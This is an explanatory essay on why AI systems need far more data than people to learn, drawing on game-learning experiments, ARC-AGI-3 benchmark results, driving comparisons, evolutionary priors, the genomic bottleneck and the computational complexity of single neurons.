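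| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can hold the player | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textures hide the surfaces, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks surround the plain blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues missing at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

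In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. With all the visual cues missing, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was, because many people gave up and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

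To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained their agent on altered versions of the small game, since the large one was too difficult for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. But when similar things no longer looked similar, it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to the agent's type of neural network, which processes similar patches of an image in the same way wherever they appear. The agent therefore did have a prior, built in by its designers, but it was unrelated to objects such as keys or ladders.

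Prior knowledge can also hurt people's performance. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment doesn't show that priors explain the whole difference in speed. Removing the visual cues made people about 11 times slower, while the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the small game. These figures come from different games, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how much of the difference is left to explain. People in the hardest version also knew that things fall, that the left arrow probably moves the player left and that a game has a goal. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier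 version hundreds of times.

### Building human assumptions into a machine

Tsividis and colleagues did the reverse and gave a machine some of the assumptions people make. They built their agent, EMPA, to assume that a game contains different kinds of objects, that something happens when two objects touch, that some objects pursue goals and that certain events end the game. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games.

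EMPA represents the rules of a game as a short program. As it plays, it scores the possible programs by Bayes' rule, the same principle Xu and Tenenbaum used to explain how children learn words:

probability of the rules ∝ prior probability × probability of what has happened so far, given those rules.

A game with ten kinds of objects could have any of more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules. In principle, 125 yes-or-no observations could single out one of them if each ruled out half of those that remained. EMPA looks for events that would help narrow down the rules. If it has never observed the player touching a blue square, it plans a way to touch one. Once it has a likely set of rules, it uses them to simulate the game and look for a way to win, breaking the task into smaller goals.

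The researchers measured how efficiently each player learned with

efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ actions taken).

EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the games, and its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times theirs in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA and the typical person finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN took 250,000 actions to finish two levels and never finished the other three.

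But EMPA had some help that people don't get. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret an image. Its programs were also in the same language the designers had used to write the games, which guaranteed that the correct rules were among the possibilities. Its speed also depended on deliberate exploration, not just on its assumptions about objects. When the researchers made it explore at random, it failed badly in games where the player must do several things in the right order before earning anything.

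The two studies are good evidence that people learn new games quickly largely because the games fit what they already assume. People learn slowly without some of those assumptions, and a machine given similar ones can learn quickly. Human learning algorithms may still be special, though. Researchers wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand, while people get theirs from evolution and childhood, and neither study tests how much data it takes to learn them.

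### Games without instructions

Most Atari agents start with random weights, a disadvantage that current language models don't have. *ARC-AGI-3* presents a set of games designed to test how quickly such models, or people, can learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released it in March 2026. Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

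Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. They designed the games to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist, things can fall or bounce, and some things act with a purpose.

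The test measures learning by counting actions. If the typical person finishes a level in 40 actions and an AI system needs 80, the system gets only part of the credit. This penalizes a system that tries everything until something works. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. People can solve every game, and the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out people who got stuck makes the standard somewhat higher than the average person's performance.

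AI systems did terribly at first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best score at launch as 0.51%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But scores soon rose very fast:

| 2026 | Model | What it could keep between moves | Score |
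|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard test conditions | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chose to write | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its full reasoning, condensed when too long | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's own memory features | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the September tests with full memory, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A model that works out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games.

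Smaller systems have made a lot of progress too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, under rules that require systems to run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard for an open model running on one graphics card for nine hours.

By this measure, the best AI systems now learn new games at least as efficiently as people, but their cost and possible prior practice make the result less impressive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in computation, while participants earned roughly $13 per attempted game plus bonuses. The games may also have been less new to the models than to people. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could use a model to invent and solve millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, then train it on the solutions. The test's designers suspect that something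 like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it correctly called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, although they hadn't specified which colours the numbers stood for. Companies could have generated similar practice games after ARC-AGI-3 came out in March. Still, the games used for official scores are not public, and a model has to discover the rules of each one by playing.

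### Do the puzzles favour human eyes?

In the earlier ARC puzzles, which aren't games, the solver sees two to four pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to reflect a shape. People see a reflection immediately, but a language model traditionally receives the grid as a string of numbers, in which a square and the one below it may be 30 numbers apart.

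*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) argues that such puzzles draw on what people have learned by looking at the world. The researchers treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. Their network had just 18 million parameters and trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids, with no text or photographs. The pairs came from 400 puzzles and an existing generator of similar examples. The researchers enlarged and moved the grids so that the network would learn that a rule doesn't depend on a shape's size or position. For each new puzzle, the network then trained for about 70 seconds on that puzzle's examples, including flipped, rotated and recoloured versions.

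A tiny network solved 54.5% of the puzzles in the first ARC test, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%, which matches the reported human average. Tiny networks can therefore do about as well as people when they have suitable visual assumptions, which supports the view that quick learning on ARC depends heavily on priors. But the network needed 400,000 examples to reach its score, while most people solve their first ARC puzzle without practice.

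Chollet's foundation deliberately designed its tests to assume some prior knowledge, called core knowledge. People may still find it easier than language models do to recognize a moving object on a grid. That would partly excuse the models' early failures, but it would also make their later scores more remarkable, because the models beat people at games that suit human vision.

### Learning to drive

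A teenager who practices driving for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, while companies such as Waymo and Tesla have drawn on billions of miles of driving.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts all 16 years of a 16-year-old's life as training data for driving, to allow for what the teenager already knows. He still finds that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. He doesn't show his calculation, but 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and driving for 1,000 to 10,000 times that long at 30 miles an hour would cover 2.8 billion to 28 billion miles. His range is plausible if the companies train on that much driving. They may not, since most miles are uneventful and add little to what a model has already learned.

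The comparison also depends on the level of skill required. New teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and a company that wants to run driverless cars needs them to be safer than that.

The LessWrong essay argues that self-driving cars need so much data partly because their small computers can only run small models, and larger models generally need less data. It estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied, nonstop driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware has. Even if the estimate is right, two years is almost 900 times as much practice as a teenager gets.

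Byrnes rejects both the car's small computer and the cost of a larger one as explanations. A company could run the test he proposes, with 18 years of general experience before 30 hours of driving, in a data centre, so the car's hardware doesn't seem like a sufficient explanation. But the fact that nobody has run this test is only moderately strong evidence that nobody could do it successfully, because companies that already have billions of miles of recordings have little reason to pay for an enormous experiment with less data. The driving comparison is therefore a good reason to think that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but we can't tell from it how many are missing or how important they are.

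Patel points out that a person can learn to control almost any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours. The hardware is evidently capable of useful work, so it isn't the main obstacle. Yet millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with these robots. But the human operator already has a lifetime of experience using their hands, and mostly has to learn how the controls correspond to movements.

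World models have helped in simulation. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects over in a robot hand. EfficientZero V2 learned simpler tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk, in 50,000 to 200,000 interactions. But in each case the agent learned a single simulated task from scratch instead of adding it to skills it already had.

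### In-context learning

The ARC-AGI-3 results are some of the strongest evidence so far that in-context learning can be fast. Frieder's system did not train on the test games. While it played, it kept files of rules it had confirmed, ideas it had ruled out and short programs it could reuse. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for recording where things were and what to do next. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through one maze, then added others for guards and moving patrols as they appeared.

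This kind of learning depends heavily on what the model can retain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, when allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the standard conditions. Its weights were the same in both cases, so some of the models' apparent slowness in the spring came from losing earlier information.

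Zeng and colleagues got similar gains by having models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, though the researchers let Fable 5 retry games on which Opus 4.8 had done badly and kept the better score. The procedure closely resembles EMPA's. The main difference is that Tsividis's team had to build in the idea of objects and goals and a language for describing them, while the language models had picked up something equivalent in training.

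In-context learning therefore mostly moves the need for data to an earlier stage. The child-scale models in the previous section can hardly learn this way. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that current models reason well only where they have enough background knowledge and where training could reward them for answers that a computer can check. It calls this strange, on the claim that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject. Dubey's players are a reason to doubt that claim, because they were intelligent adults who moved around a simple game almost at random when it lacked familiar cues.

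It is less clear how far in-context learning extends beyond puzzles. The ARC games are turn-based, with fixed rules and a definite end, whereas a driver has to react immediately to people who may behave unpredictably. Patel notes that companies pay billions of dollars a year for expert examples and practice tasks, which would be odd if their models could learn any office job from a manual. They may spend this money partly because in-context learning doesn't last, so they still have to train permanent skills into the weights.

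## How much of the difference was supplied by evolution?

Comparing a child with a language model that starts from random weights may be unfair, because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have already shaped the child's brain. On this view, evolution was the brain's pretraining, and the words a child hears only adjust the result, while the model has to learn from text what the child inherits.

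In a well-known paper, *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animals owe more to evolution than to clever learning. He describes two nested learning processes. Each animal learns from its own experience, and natural selection keeps the genes of animals that leave more offspring, so over many generations the genes come to reflect regularities in the world. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both processes do for animals. Zador therefore thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the engineers' term for training on labelled examples.

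### What animals and babies can do at birth

A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and Zador notes that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions that newly hatched turtles head for the sea. Even a perfect learning algorithm couldn't explain such behaviour, because these animals have had almost no data to learn from.

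Other early abilities may need less innate knowledge than they seem to. The psychologist Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a shape on a screen, turning through a limited range of angles. The chicks could later recognize it from angles they had never seen. But when Wood and colleagues trained standard vision networks on simulated footage of what such a chick would see, the networks also learned to recognize the object from new angles.

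The evidence about faces is also mixed. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador cites research in which monkeys raised without seeing any faces preferred them when they first saw them. In 2017, however, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys they had raised this way showed no such preference and did not develop the brain areas that normally respond to faces.

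The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies are born with core knowledge, a few basic expectations about objects, people, number and space. For example, she thinks babies expect an object to hold together as it moves. Philip Kellman and Spelke tested this in 1983 by showing four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid all but its two ends. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had assumed that the visible ends belonged to one object.

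When Alan Slater and colleagues tried this with newborns in 1990, they got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, which suggests that babies learn to see the two ends as one object during their first months. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues later found that newborns could already do this if the rod's motion was easier for them to see. Other critics, such as Marshall Haith, object to the method itself, because a baby who looks longer at something has noticed a difference but may not have any expectations about how objects behave.

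Even if Spelke is right, core knowledge is a short list of assumptions. It could help a child learn what "cup" refers to, but it contains no words. Zador acknowledges that humans are outliers who spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. People have been reading for only about 5,000 years and driving for little more than a century, so evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either.

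### How much fits into a genome?

The main objection to evolution as pretraining is that the human genome is too small to store a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms and so holds 2 bits:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

This is roughly the capacity of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* points out. Zador estimates how much space a complete wiring diagram would need. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which of them a synapse connects to. With 100 trillion synapses, the total is

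100 trillion synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and this doesn't include the strength of each synapse. Even at a single bit per synapse, the genome would be about 17,000 times too small. It also has to describe the rest of the body. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. It has only 302 neurons, so its genome could easily list every connection.

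Patel uses the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The most capable models take up terabytes, so the genome is far too small to hold a comparable set of weights. At 2 bytes per weight, the genome's 750 megabytes would hold 375 million weights, enough for three copies of GPT-2 small.

The genome also holds far less information than the text that models learn from. If a token carries 4 bits, as in the earlier comparison with vision, the genome holds as much information as 1.5 billion tokens. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is about 27,000 times larger. Evolution therefore can't have given children enough facts to make up for the text they haven't read.

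But a few bits of the right information can save a great deal of data. The learner in the mushroom example needed four mushrooms instead of 1,024 because of an assumption that fits into one sentence. The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass to the brain, but we can't determine from it how much experience this information saves.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

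Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be an advantage. A genome that can't encode every detail has to encode general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could presumably have been larger if that had been useful.

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small artificial genome could hold a working skill, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They started with a network of 636,010 parameters that learned to recognize handwritten digits. Their genome was a set of smaller networks with 1,973 parameters in all. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. A small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate the strength, or weight, of the connection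 between them, so running the small networks on every pair produced all the large network's weights.

The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small ones to reproduce its weights. They rebuilt the large network from the small ones' output and repeated the process 500 times. By the end, a newly built network recognized 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a network with random weights and 98% for a fully trained one. Even with a genome of 613 parameters, a new network recognized 79%.

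The method also worked for harder tasks. A network for sorting photographs into ten categories started at 76% accuracy after 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training. A network for the video game BeamRider still played well from the start after about 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks with feedback loops could also be much more compressible without performing worse.

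After its head start, the photograph network learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score, which surprised the researchers. Whether the head start helped with a new task depended on how similar it was to the original one. The genome for digits slightly slowed down learning to recognize clothes, apparently because the network first had to unlearn the digits. The genome for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. It helped as much as copying all the original weights, which took up 92 times as much space.

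These experiments make it plausible that a genome can hold complicated innate skills. They don't show that evolution could find such a genome, because the small networks learned directly from weights that the large one had acquired through training. Animals have no such way to pass on what they learn. The brain would also need far greater compression than any of these networks achieved.

### Wiring, learning rules and timing

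A genome can save space by describing how to build a brain instead of describing the finished brain. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Brains seem to be built with such rules, since much of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may consist of many copies of the same basic circuit.

Simple wiring rules can produce useful behaviour. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to adjust only how likely one type of cell was to connect to another. The resulting networks could control movement without having learned to.

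Evolution can also shape how a brain learns. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) evolved compact rules for changing a network's connections during its lifetime. A good rule takes little space in the genome but improves everything the animal learns afterwards. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* guesses that the human brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimized by evolution, and doubts that the design of language models reflects nearly as many. The number is speculative, but the genome has room for a much more elaborate learning method than gradient descent, which a programmer can write in a few lines.

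Genes also control when different parts of the brain mature. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a network learned complex sentences only if its memory was short at first and grew later. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this benefit in 1999, so it isn't clear that starting with a short memory helps. If it does, evolution could improve learning by timing the brain's development, without storing any knowledge of language in the genes.

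### Are innate rewards the important part?

According to Patel, who interviewed him, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks evolution's most important contribution was the brain's loss functions. A loss function defines what a system learns to do better. Language models are pretrained with a single, simple one. Marblestone suggests that the brain has many, which apply to different areas and take effect at different ages. They would include innate rewards for eating, satisfying curiosity and being with others.

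Such rewards could reduce the amount of data a child needs by directing the child towards useful experiences. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that newborns have a crude mechanism that turns them towards anything resembling a face, while a separate system learns what faces look like. The crude mechanism would take very little space in the genome but would ensure that the baby sees plenty of faces. A social drive might similarly explain why the American babies in Patricia Kuhl's study learned Mandarin sounds from a visitor but not from a video.

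Byrnes agrees that innate rewards are essential but thinks people learn quickly mainly because of their learning algorithm. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he places the rewards mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch, using a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. He rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it implies that the cortex can do useful things before it has learned anything. Steven Pinker, Joshua Tenenbaum and others disagree, and think people are born with more structured knowledge.

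Byrnes thinks rewards mostly determine what people want. He points out that MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This shows that a reward is necessary, but it doesn't rule out that a better one would speed up learning.

Experiments with artificial agents suggest that curiosity strongly affects what an agent can learn. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* put simulated fish in virtual tanks and gave them a general-purpose learning algorithm and a reward for curiosity. They began to swim in groups and to prefer fish that looked like their tank mates, although nobody had given them a social drive. Some social behaviour may therefore need no reward of its own.

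Curiosity alone doesn't make an agent efficient, though. DeepMind's Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 Atari games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of continuous play. EfficientZero V2, which has a world model, needed two hours per game to beat the human average, but it failed in games where rewards are hard to find. The comparison mildly favours Byrnes, because the change in algorithm saved far more data. But human rewards are probably much richer than a bonus for novelty, and nobody has tested an artificial version of the full set of them.

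### Installing priors in a network

If evolution gave people good priors, engineers might be able to give a network similar ones before it sees any language. One way is meta-learning, in which a network practises many small learning tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used it to address an old criticism by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks can't combine familiar parts in new ways as people do. Someone who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean, for example, can immediately "skip twice". Lake and Baroni trained a network on a changing series of such tasks and reported that it became about as systematic as people. They didn't measure how much less English a child-scale model would need.

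McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to give a neural network a preference for simple rules. They began with a program that generated artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. The program was more likely to generate languages with shorter descriptions.

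The researchers trained a copy of the network on some example strings from each invented language, then tested it on others. They used the copy's mistakes to adjust the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, they gave the network 56 languages that had not been in its training. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for such languages, while an ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many.

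The benefit for English was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which is about 15 months' worth by Frank's estimate. The network with the prior reached a perplexity of 19.67, and the ordinary one reached 19.75. The prior helped more when data was scarce. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

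Critics dispute even the result for artificial languages. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) found that the network did worse on new strings if it trained for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had allowed. The original test also considered only the 25 most common strings of each language, many of which the network had already seen.

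Well and colleagues therefore examined a language in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 38 of each. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, so it would succeed at any length. The network clearly learned more than the strings it had seen, but it had not learned to count. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) offers the plausible explanation that such networks acquire useful mechanisms, such as rough counters, instead of a general preference for simplicity. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* concludes that the simulations don't support the claim of rapid learning for English either.

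A simpler approach is to train a model on artificial data before any real text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has to be closed later, much as the beginning of a clause creates an expectation about its end. After this training, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule, and found that they prepared a model for language better than ordinary web text did.

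Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from such grids, but it vanished when they chose the random starting weights differently. In further experiments, both brackets and grids still helped models that received only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. Extra passes over the real text helped more for the same amount of computation, which matters to an engineer but less to someone asking what a prior could do for a child. A child-scale model seems to benefit from artificial data because it has so little text.

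Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, came closer to imitating evolution. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program that generated artificial training data, keeping a new version only if it helped a tiny network learn real text or computer code. The resulting programs reduced the training steps needed by 9% to 33% compared with programs written by people. This table compares the savings:

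| What prepared the network | What it then learned | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Invented languages (McCoy and Griffiths) | Artificial languages, judged by common strings | About 90% fewer examples |
| Invented languages (McCoy and Griffiths) | English, 8.5 million words | 0.4% lower perplexity |
| Brackets (Hu and colleagues) | English, 1.6 billion tokens | 33% fewer tokens |
| Programs improved by search (Gu and colleagues) | Text and computer code | 9–33% fewer steps than with hand-written programs |

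Gu and colleagues also cite *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), in which models reached the same loss with 14% to 45% less data. In every case where researchers measured how much real text or code a prior saved, it reduced the amount needed by less than a factor of two, while the data gap between humans and models is a factor of tens of thousands or more.

Either evolution contributed little to closing this gap, or nobody has found the right priors yet. There is some reason to suspect the latter, since EMPA learned simple games about as efficiently as people when given hand-written assumptions about objects and goals. Brackets and grids probably capture only a small part of what would help a child learn a language.

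### Why do trained models still need so many examples?

Patel also objects to the evolutionary explanation because a pretrained model still needs far more examples than a person to learn a further skill. If pretraining on trillions of tokens merely gave a model the equivalent of what evolution gives a newborn, the model should then need about as few examples as a person.

This is no longer true of every skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. But many skills that companies want a model to keep still require a lot of additional training, and missing background knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. A model that has read much of the internet knows more about accounting than most people who start training as accountants.

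Experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues show that a network can have a head start without being able to learn quickly. Their compressed networks began with a skill but then improved no faster than other networks at the same level. Something similar may be true of a pretrained model, which starts a new task with a lot of relevant knowledge but still learns through many small changes to its weights.

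Patel's objection is therefore strong against the idea that evolution mainly gave people knowledge, but much weaker against the idea that it gave them a better way of learning. Reading more text would not give a model the brain's learning rules or innate rewards, so we should expect the model to keep needing many examples for each new skill. Patel leans towards this second view, that evolution probably found the brain's loss functions and the settings of its learning process, while each person learns the equivalent of a model's weights during their lifetime.

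## Is the brain more complex than its number of neurons suggests?

In the simplest picture of the brain, a neuron adds up its inputs and sends a pulse if the total is high enough. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described such a unit in 1943, and AI models still use very similar units. In *Local processors*, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) call this the point-neuron model because it ignores the cell's shape.

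Real neurons do much more than the artificial neurons in AI models. Some people conclude that the models are far simpler than the brain and that this is why they need so much data to learn. Whether that's right depends on how much of the biological detail contributes to computation, and on whether more computation would let a learner use less data.

### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Until 2009 it was 100 billion, which had no clear source, as Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. In 2009, a team that included Suzana Herculano-Houzel turned brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted nuclei in samples of the suspension. The brains of four men contained 79 to 95 billion neurons, with an average of 86.1 billion.

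Goriely, an Oxford mathematician, objects that four brains can't support such a precise figure. The counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, so the 95% margin of error for the average is

3.182 × 8.1 billion ÷ √4 ≈ 13 billion,

where 3.182 is the statistical multiplier for a sample of four. The true average for such men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a likely range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter on average, but the lightest of the five had almost as many neurons as any of the others.

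Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the established figure and stressed how difficult it is to study human brains after death. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because even figures as far apart as 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two.

Where the neurons are matters more. Only about 16 billion human neurons are in the cortex, though *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum.

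Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, so researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, usually between 1,000 and 10,000. This gives roughly 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, on the grounds that each synapse belongs to two neurons. By any of these estimates, the brain has far more synapses than current language models have weights.

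### What one threshold unit cannot do

A simple neuron can't compute a function called exclusive or (XOR), which would require it to fire only when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is active. Each input is 1 if active and 0 if not. The neuron multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and fires if aX + bY is greater than a threshold θ.

| X | Y | Should the neuron fire? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
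| 0 | 0 | No | θ is at least 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | a is greater than θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | b is greater than θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | a + b is at most θ |

These requirements contradict one another. If a and b are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, and since θ isn't negative, the sum is also greater than θ. The neuron therefore has to fire when both inputs are active.

Three such units can solve the problem together. One fires if X + Y is greater than 0.5, meaning at least one input is active. Another fires if X + Y is greater than 1.5, meaning both are. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and fires if the result is greater than 0.5. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* explains that the earliest artificial networks could not compute XOR because they lacked the extra layer this requires.

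A single human neuron may be able to compute exclusive or (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports recordings from dendrites in human brain tissue that revealed an unusual electrical pulse, carried by calcium. Most pulses are all-or-nothing, but this one was largest when the stimulus barely reached the threshold and shrank as the stimulus grew stronger.

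Suppose X and Y each supply a stimulus of 1 and the dendrite's threshold is 0.9. Either input alone causes a large pulse. Together they supply 2, which is so far above the threshold that the pulse is too small for the cell body to respond. The dendrite therefore computes XOR, since it produces a large pulse only when exactly one input is active.

Gidon et al. recorded the pulses in real tissue but demonstrated XOR only in a computer model of the neuron. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, also cautioned that the team didn't know how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active, according to ECN, a neuroscience centre in Berlin. Almost nothing was known about the same dendrites in other species, except rodents.

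*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) tested the model with less orderly inputs, giving each synapse its own random sequence of pulses. The neuron still computed XOR, whether the active synapses were close together or spread over several branches, and so did two neurons with other shapes. The computation failed when all the synapses were active at the same instant. The result makes the idea more plausible, but the simulations used the same description of the calcium pulse as the original model, so they can't confirm that neurons in a living brain compute XOR. If they do, each of these dendrites replaces about three artificial units, a useful but modest gain.

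### Imitating a whole neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They started with a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and fed random pulses into its synapses. Then they trained networks of various sizes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire.

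One artificial unit was enough to imitate a textbook neuron, which just adds its inputs and fires past a threshold. Imitating the rat neuron took a network of seven layers. In the version published in 2021, it took five to eight layers and usually about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Beniaguev had expected three or four layers.

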